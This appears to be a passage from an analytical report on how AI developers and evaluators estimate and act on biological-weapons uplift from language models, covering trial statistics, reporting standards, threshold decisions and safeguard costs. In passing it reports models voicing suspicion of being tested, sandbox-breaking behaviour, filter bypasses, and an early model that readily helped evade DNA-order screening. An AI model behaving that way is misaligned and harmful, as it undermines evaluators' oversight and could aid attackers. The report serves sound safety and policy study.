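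The evaluator should then ask what would still stop the actor. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials for their trial and simplified some of the work. They also tested the tasks separately, so a participant who completed all of them had not run a whole project. Suppose 40% of people succeed at the part of a project that a trial covers, and 10% of those would get past the remaining obstacles. The overall success rate is then 4%. If the model also doubles the chance of getting past the remaining obstacles, the rate is 8%. The evaluator should therefore check whether the model helps with the obstacles too, because otherwise listing them can make any model look safe.

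### Bounding the answer with two tests

Because one test rarely protects against both kinds of error, bounding uses two. The first is easier than the real task, so anyone who fails it would almost certainly fail the real task too. The second is close to the real task, so success on it is alarming.

McCaslin and colleagues call the corresponding scores "rule out" and "rule in" thresholds. In their invented example, science undergraduates average 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, but a higher score is only slight evidence that the model has it.

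Most tests so far have been the easy kind. According to Ho and Berg, automatically marked question tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations in the reports they examined, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes how companies raise the difficulty each time newer models pass.

An example with invented numbers shows how to combine the results of two tests. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model could help a beginner make a weapon. If it could, it would pass the easy test 99% of the time and the hard test 50% of the time. If it couldn't, it would pass them 60% and 2% of the time. Assume the results are otherwise independent.

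| Result | Probability that the model could help |
|---|---|
| Before testing | 20% |
| Fails the easy test | 0.6% |
| Passes the easy test, fails the hard one | 17% |
| Passes both | 91% |

The third row resembles the present situation in biology, where models beat experts on written questions but Active Site's laboratory trial found no clear gain. In the example, the evaluator learns almost nothing from this combination because half of the dangerous models would fail the hard test. If evaluators improved the test so that 90% of dangerous models passed, a failure would lower the probability to 4%.

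Active Site's trial could overstate or understate a real attacker's chances of success. It was easier than a real project in the ways described earlier, but participants had only eight weeks and could not study the tasks between sessions or ask anyone for help. A real attacker might not face those limits, so failure in the trial does not rule out success elsewhere. A test meant to rule out danger would have to relax all of these limits.

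### What four successes among 77 people show

Once evaluators have checked a result, they still have to decide how far it should move the estimate. In Active Site's trial, four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks. We can compare three possible values for the true success rate with models. The first, 6.6%, is the rate in the internet group, so it represents models that make no difference. The others are 10% and 20%. If the true rate is p, the chance of exactly four successes is

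1,353,275 × p⁴ × (1 − p)⁷³,

where the first number counts the ways to choose four people out of 77.

| True success rate | Chance of exactly four successes | How many times less likely than at 6.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 17.6% | – |
| 10% | 6.2% | 2.8 |
| 20% | 0.018% | about 960 |

The result therefore favors a rate of 6.6% over 20% by about 1,000 to 1, but over 10% by only about 3 to 1. To update on the result, a forecaster multiplies the starting probability of each rate by the chance in the middle column, then scales the products so that they add up to 100%. A worried forecaster might start by giving a probability of 10% to a true rate of 6.6%, 30% to a rate of 10%, and 60% to a rate of 20%. After the trial, these probabilities become 48.5%, 51.2% and 0.3%. The forecaster can now nearly rule out the 20% rate, but can't tell whether the models made no difference or raised the rate by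 about half.

Even that comparison treats the internet group's rate as known, although it rests on only five successes. If the true rate without models were 3%, a group of 76 would produce five or more successes about 8% of the time. A 10% rate with models would then be more than triple the rate without them. So the trial is strong evidence against a high success rate, but much weaker evidence about uplift.

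The odds of 1,000 to 1 apply to the models of mid-2025. Suppose a forecaster gave 6.6% and 20% equal chances before the trial and now wants to estimate the rate with 2026 models. The forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the new models are about as helpful as the old ones, and a 30% chance that they differ so much that the trial is no guide. The probability of the 20% rate is then

0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 15%.

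The odds against it were 1,000 to 1 and are now less than 6 to 1, which is a probability of about 15%. Nearly all of that 15% comes from doubt about the new models, so even a far larger trial of the old ones would hardly reduce it. Hong and colleagues themselves mention newer AI systems that specialise in biology and make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences.

The odds also apply only to people like the participants, working on those tasks for eight weeks. Someone who expects a 20% success rate among biology graduates with a year to spare need not change that forecast nearly as much. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be an appropriate estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

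### Agreeing in advance what would count

Pre-registration, a dated public record of a study's plan, makes it harder for researchers to choose an analysis that suits the results. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome first and their full analysis plan later, but before they knew which participants had access to AI models. They also fixed in advance when they would take random numbers from a public source to assign the groups, so that outsiders could check the assignment.

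They did change some of the rules. After the trial ended, they cut the amount of harmless virus that participants had to produce by four-fifths, because of limits in the materials they had supplied. They made this change before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have used it to favour either group. Without a dated record, a reader might suspect that they had chosen the new pass mark to get a better result.

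Pre-registration does not stop researchers from choosing an unsuitable test. A sceptic might register a task that no beginner could complete, and a worried researcher might register one that a good chatbot makes trivial. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design the study together and write down beforehand which results would change their minds.

This also shows whether a study can settle the dispute. If one side expects 6.6% of novices with models to succeed and the other expects 20%, results from 30 to 40 people would on average be enough for odds of 20 to 1. If the second side expects only 10%, the study would need about 400 people with models. Both sides should work out how many participants they need before they spend nearly $2 million on a trial. They should also agree on which models to use and how much training to give participants, or the losing side can blame either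 one. The main risk is that they compromise on a task that neither side considers important.

Replication by an outside team can catch errors that run through the original team's work, such as those caused by an unusual laboratory or a faulty instruction. It is difficult in this field because outsiders may lack access to private questions or to versions of a model without safeguards, but repeating even part of a test can help. OpenAI's report on o3 gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59% on an early version of the VCT that asked for one correct answer per question, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio tested both models with its recommended format, which requires all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report, so there is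 no reason to think that OpenAI chose the easier one to hide progress.

### Do developers report enough to check their claims?

An outsider can apply these checks only if the developer describes what it did. STREAM, the standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological question tests. They cover how evaluators built and marked a test, how they elicited the model's abilities, how people scored on it and how the developer reached its conclusion. They also cover how long the safety team had to consider the results before release and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer may show it to an independent body and publish that body's confirmation instead.

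Developers should state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance. This is especially useful against errors in both directions. If a company rates a model as low risk but can't name a result that would have led to a higher rating, its tests may have had no influence on the decision.

Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria, apparently by treating alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders, as one. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of these. But any single test usually met far fewer:

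- OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another;
- Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test;
- Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They gave no example questions, no full account of elicitation and no clear statement of what would have overturned their conclusions. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted to know what combination of results would have changed the risk rating. Anthropic's report also referred to a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions required planning or only the recall of facts.

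STREAM did not exist when the companies published these reports, so they had not ignored it. But Reed and colleagues deliberately chose companies with relatively detailed reports, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse. All three assessors had helped to write STREAM and were applying their own criteria, although they invited the companies to object before they finalised the ratings. The assessors thought that reporting was becoming more detailed, and results from spring 2025 can't show how well developers report now.

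STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a report could also meet every criterion and still describe a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary advice for trials with people. They want organisers to monitor whether participants secretly use AI at home, help each other or contaminate shared equipment. In Active Site's trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools. Excluding them did not change any of the conclusions, though others may have used AI without admitting it.

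### Who gains from a high or a low estimate?

People can produce biased estimates without lying. They choose which questions to study, when to stop checking and which results to emphasize, and their interests can affect each choice without their noticing.

Developers lose money when they delay a release, and their safety teams may have only days to interpret the results. Both pressures favour low estimates. McCaslin and colleagues cite worse cases from other industries, including the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases are a good reason to demand evidence from AI developers, but they don't show that AI developers do the same. A developer may also benefit from a high estimate, because a warning about a model advertises how powerful it is and may encourage rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Ho and Berg reviewed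 the evidence from outside Anthropic and judged its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 largely justified, which is a reason not to dismiss them as marketing.

Outside evaluators depend on developers for access to unreleased models, so they may hesitate to publish harsh findings. They also get more work if people believe the tests matter. SecureBio says it follows a standard for independent assessments from the AI Evaluator Forum, and it has published some of its reports independently of the developers. In SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, a member of the organisation calls tests of models "imperfect and often noisy" and ranks them only one level above theoretical arguments. This admission is more persuasive from an organisation that makes such tests than it would be from a critic.

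As with the weapons experts in Lugar's survey, funding and self-selection may push biosecurity organisations towards high estimates. The same SecureBio author writes that theoretical arguments about AI and biology drew many people, including the author, into the field. Agreement among biosecurity staff is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who chose their careers for other reasons.

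Critics have interests as well. A scholar who has argued for years that tacit knowledge protects us would be embarrassed if a chatbot could replace that knowledge. Companies that publish their models for anyone to download benefit from low estimates, as do biologists who worry about new restrictions on their research.

We can't correct for these biases by subtracting a fixed amount from everyone's estimate, because we don't know how large each bias is and some people have interests on both sides. It is more useful to ask whether the same people would have published the opposite result. Two funders of Active Site's trial, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of AI developers) and Sentinel Bio (which funds biosecurity work), each had a representative on its advisory board, which approved publication. Hong and colleagues say that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over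 it. The two funders might have preferred different results, and because the organisers had registered the trial, outsiders would have noticed if the results had never appeared.

Few people work in this field, so evaluators also need to check whether their sources are independent. Luca Righetti built the six-factor risk model described earlier, was a senior author of Active Site's trial, and helped write both STREAM and the assessment of the three developers' reports. He also co-wrote the 2025 study that asked experts how AI would change the risk of an epidemic. Each of these may be sound, but a forecaster who counts them as five independent opinions will be overconfident.

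## Turning an estimate into a decision

A developer with a finished model has to choose safeguards for it even if the estimate of the danger could be ten times too high or too low. Most large developers prepare for this by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have promised to act. The promise does not specify how sure they must be that a model has reached the threshold.

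A developer could add safeguards only after a test or trial has demonstrated that the model provides uplift, or it could add them whenever uplift cannot be ruled out. Suppose, for illustration, that "demonstrated" means a probability above 95% and "ruled out" means one below 5%. Models between those cut-offs would get safeguards only under the second rule, and the evidence places many recent models in that range.

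Active Site's laboratory trial shows why the choice of rule matters. It was too small to reliably detect a moderate rise in novices' success, so a developer who waited for a significant result before adding protection could easily release a dangerous model without it. Under the other rule, the trial's result would not have been enough to clear the models.

Anthropic wrote the second rule into its policy, which requires stricter safeguards if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. Because of the word "sufficiently", the company has to judge how much doubt is acceptable. Without that word, the rule would cover almost any model, since nobody can prove that a chatbot will never help an attacker.

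### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic first applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) sets the threshold for them at significant help for people with a basic technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons. The company had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below that threshold. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic applied the safeguards without having determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, says in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

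The test results were only part of the reason Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had already decided to use them on its next leading model whether or not it had found them necessary, partly for practice. The decision therefore doesn't give outsiders strong evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous. The safeguards also covered less than the threshold did, because the new classifiers, programs that read requests and answers and block harmful ones, at first dealt only with biological weapons.

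Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats it as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said that it had no definitive evidence of such help, and its results were indeed mixed:

- On virology troubleshooting, the agent did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human score of 40%.
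- On open questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it did best of the models tested but stayed below the median expert's 42%.
- On questions about tacit knowledge, it beat the score of an expert at the 80th percentile (63%) but not the experts' consensus answers (80%).

Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, and that its mistakes could set semi-experienced users back by months. So the clearest evidence of uplift was for people with more training than the novices in OpenAI's threshold.

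OpenAI mainly argued that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several improvements can together move a model across it even if each looks minor. This is sensible, but we can't tell from it which model crossed the threshold. OpenAI also uses biological tests as indicators for the whole category, so the chemical half of the rating is based on little chemical evidence.

When ChatGPT agent came out, the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak wrote on X that releasing it without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). NTI's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating, and in 2026 it rated all three of its GPT-5.6 models High.

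### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic's 2026 documents use separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. In its September system card, Anthropic describes a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

| Date | Model | Developer's judgement |
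|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out the CBRN threshold |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, without definitive evidence |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1 but not CB-2 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | CB-1 but not CB-2 |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty" |
| October 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-6 | High but not Critical, the next level up |

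For known weapons, Anthropic still applies safeguards when in doubt. It says that even Sonnet 5.5, from a less capable class of models, gets the protections of a CB-1 model. For novel weapons, the company admits to doubt but concludes that its models fall below the CB-2 threshold. A strict "cannot rule out" rule would require it to treat them as CB-2. The policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk (see *Section 2*). OpenAI took the stricter approach to computer security that August, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in a new model.

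In Anthropic's defence, the missing CB-2 label may have changed little in practice. Fable, the public version of its strongest model, blocks most biological research tasks, and only vetted organisations can use Mythos, the version without those blocks. Such restrictions, as well as the rating, are evidence of how cautious a developer is.

The CB-2 threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it used to refer to assisting moderately resourced teams backed by experts, and now requires a model to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on its face the new version is harder to meet, because a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. Anthropic thought an unprotected Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers,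 which might have been enough under the older wording. Anyone forecasting when a model will reach CB-2 needs to say which version they mean.

### Decisions from October to December 2026

On 30 October OpenAI published its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). GPT-Rosalind-6 is OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with looser limits on biology, and only approved organisations can use it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it answered 78.3% of the questions correctly on a test of hazardous knowledge, just below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80% for High. When the company counted every refusal as a correct answer, in case safety training was hiding knowledge, the score rose to 85.0%.

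This adjustment counts refusals as correct answers because the developer cannot rule out that the model could have answered those questions. That makes sense for a developer whose main fear is missing a danger, but a model that refused every question would score 100%. Testing a version that doesn't refuse is more informative. The release also shows why a capability rating isn't enough to decide who should have access. Astra and Rosalind have the same underlying abilities, yet Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and Rosalind 9.4%, because OpenAI trusts Rosalind's approved users more.

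Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The suspicion also makes a low test score less useful for ruling out a danger.

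OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct jump in biological ability. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and did worse than its predecessor on two other tests.

SecureBio's most important finding was a weakness in the safeguards. When it switched off the outer filters and asked an early version of the model for help evading the screening of DNA orders, the model refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. With the filters on, every version had refused. OpenAI then supplied a corrected version that refused every time, even without the filters. The estimate of what the model could do had hardly changed, but the test still led OpenAI to fix the weakness before release.

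### What each error costs

A developer can make two errors. A false alarm puts costly safeguards on a harmless model, and a miss leaves a dangerous one unprotected. Anthropic calls the computing cost of its 2025 classifiers "moderate" and gives no sum, so let us invent a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year in computing, staff and lost research. Count the damage from an epidemic as $1 trillion, which is a low figure if a million people die. The safeguard pays if it lowers the yearly probability of an epidemic by more than

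$1 billion / $1 trillion = 0.1 percentage points.

In Righetti's model, AI that crosses his threshold adds about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly risk. If the safeguard prevents half of that, it saves 0.45% of $1 trillion, or $4.5 billion a year. It saves nothing if the AI is harmless. A false alarm therefore wastes $1 billion, while a miss costs a net $3.5 billion. The safeguard is worth its price if the probability that the AI is dangerous exceeds 1/4.5, or 22%.

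| Yearly risk that a dangerous model adds | Saving if the model is dangerous | Probability of danger at which the safeguard pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 points | $0.45 billion | never |
| 0.9 points | $4.5 billion | 22% |
| 9 points | $45 billion | 2.2% |

With the highest risk, "cannot rule out" is close to the right rule. With the lowest, the safeguard would be a waste even if we knew the model was dangerous. In the middle case, the developer should act long before anyone has shown uplift, but a 5% chance that the model is dangerous is not enough. Multiplying the damage by ten has the same effect as multiplying the risk by ten, so someone who estimates the damage at $10 trillion should read one row further down.

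The safeguard's price matters just as much. If it cost $100 million, the three probabilities would be 22%, 2.2% and 0.22%. A cheap filter is therefore much easier to justify than keeping a model off the market.

The assumption that the safeguard prevents half of the added risk may be too generous. If most attackers switched to another company's model and the safeguard prevented only 5%, every saving in the table would be a tenth as large. Safeguards also sometimes fail to run. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an 11-month gap when Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Contractors are probably less likely than the public to include an attacker, but a calculation that assumes the safeguard is always on would still overstate its benefit.

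Finally, the developer pays the $1 billion, while nearly all the damage from an epidemic would fall on other people. A company that considered only its own finances would spend too little on protection.

### The case for precaution

Safeguards can be reversed, unlike an epidemic, so it is safer to start strictly and relax the rules as evidence arrives. A false alarm then does harm only until it is discovered. Anthropic did something like this with Fable 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

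Critics can answer that delay does irreversible harm too. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up work on vaccines and treatments, and the deaths of people waiting for a treatment are as irreversible as deaths in an attack. The calculation should include those deaths. They are a strong argument against withholding a model from everyone, but a weaker one against a filter that can be lifted for vetted medical researchers.

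Precaution also makes up for slow tests. If developers waited for a laboratory trial like Active Site's to show uplift before taking precautions, the public would already have been using the model for a long time by then. OpenAI also says its test results are only a lower bound on what a model can do.

The weakness of this argument is that a developer can always make it, because tests will always lag behind the newest model. A developer that relies on it should say in advance what result would lead it to remove the safeguards. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might lift ASL-3 if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold, but it didn't say what result would show that.

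### The case against precaution

Filters catch far more scientists than attackers. Suppose that one in 100,000 people who ask a model about biology means harm. A filter that catches 99% of attackers and wrongly stops 1% of everyone else will stop about 1,000 innocent people for each attacker it catches. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found the range of biology questions that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model "sometimes comically" broad.

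Anthropic reported that biology blocks fell a further 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. If both cuts applied to the same kind of use, only about 9% of the original blocks would remain. Either most of the early blocks were false alarms or the company now accepts more risk. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's.

Developers usually respond by offering vetted access, through programmes such as the one for GPT-Rosalind-6. This helps established laboratories more than students or small groups, who may struggle to prove they have proper governance. Vetting can also fail. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users' work might have supported biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens quote its conclusion that the cases do not show an imminent threat, but that state-linked researchers "routinely evade our access controls".

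If developers rate one model after another as dangerous and no attack follows, people may stop believing the warnings, as they did with forecasts of terrorism after 2001. But a few years without an attack are only weak evidence that a High rating was wrong, because the rating is not a prediction of an attack within a year. Developers could make this clearer by publishing a probability with each rating. They could also lower a rating when new evidence shows that the model is less dangerous than they thought, because if ratings only ever go up, outsiders will reasonably suspect that developers assign them out of habit.

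A third objection is that work on models takes effort away from better barriers. Screening orders for synthetic DNA can stop attackers who use any company's model or none at all, while a developer's filter affects only its own users. AI companies pay for the filters and would not necessarily give the same sum to DNA suppliers, but the field's few specialists could spend their time on screening instead.

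The two barriers also depend on each other. In SecureBio's assessment, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the test of evading DNA screening. A model without such safeguards could help people get past screening, so better screening is a poor reason to neglect the models' refusals.

### Risk added to models already released

Developers increasingly judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of models people can already use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This reasoning is incomplete but sound, because withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can already get equally good help elsewhere.

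The comparison has to be with models that the same attackers can use. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Fable 5, its most capable model on general release. But when Anthropic assessed Sonnet 5, it pointed to more capable models that included the Mythos class, whose full biological abilities are open only to vetted organisations. An attacker without access to Mythos gains nothing from its existence, so a public model could be weaker than Mythos and still add to the danger. (Anthropic also judged Sonnet 5's uplift directly and called it limited, with some uncertainty.)

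The baseline can also drift upward because small increases multiply, as with the ten successive models imagined earlier. If six successive models each raised novices' success rate by a fifth, a developer could approve a total rise from 5% to 14.9%, which it would have refused in a single step. Competitors can cause the same drift by citing each other's models as the baseline. Once one of them publishes a model for download, nobody can withdraw the copies, so the baseline does not come down again.

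OpenAI tried to avoid this problem with its argument about small improvements to ChatGPT agent. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards likewise targeted help beyond what was possible "without large language models", a baseline that does not change when a competitor releases a new model. Reflection AI's trial of Beam had no internet-only group, so it could not have detected the drift.

Developers need both comparisons. Comparing a new model with existing ones shows whether withholding it would help. The comparison with a world without AI shows how much danger all the releases together have added, and so how much governments should spend on screening, vaccines and other defences. If the new model adds little danger but all the releases together have added a lot, restricting the new model will achieve little, and those defences become more urgent.

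### What governments have done

A single company can't stop attackers from switching to a competitor, but a government can set the same rule for every developer under its authority. Attackers could still download models from abroad. Bettelheim and Owens describe the American system in September 2026 as voluntary consultations between companies and officials, with growing calls for compulsory review.

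In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*, it acted after researchers found a way around the models' filters. Anthropic suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. Officials were thus responding to the failure of a safeguard, with no new estimate of biological uplift reported, and legitimate users lost access along with any attackers.
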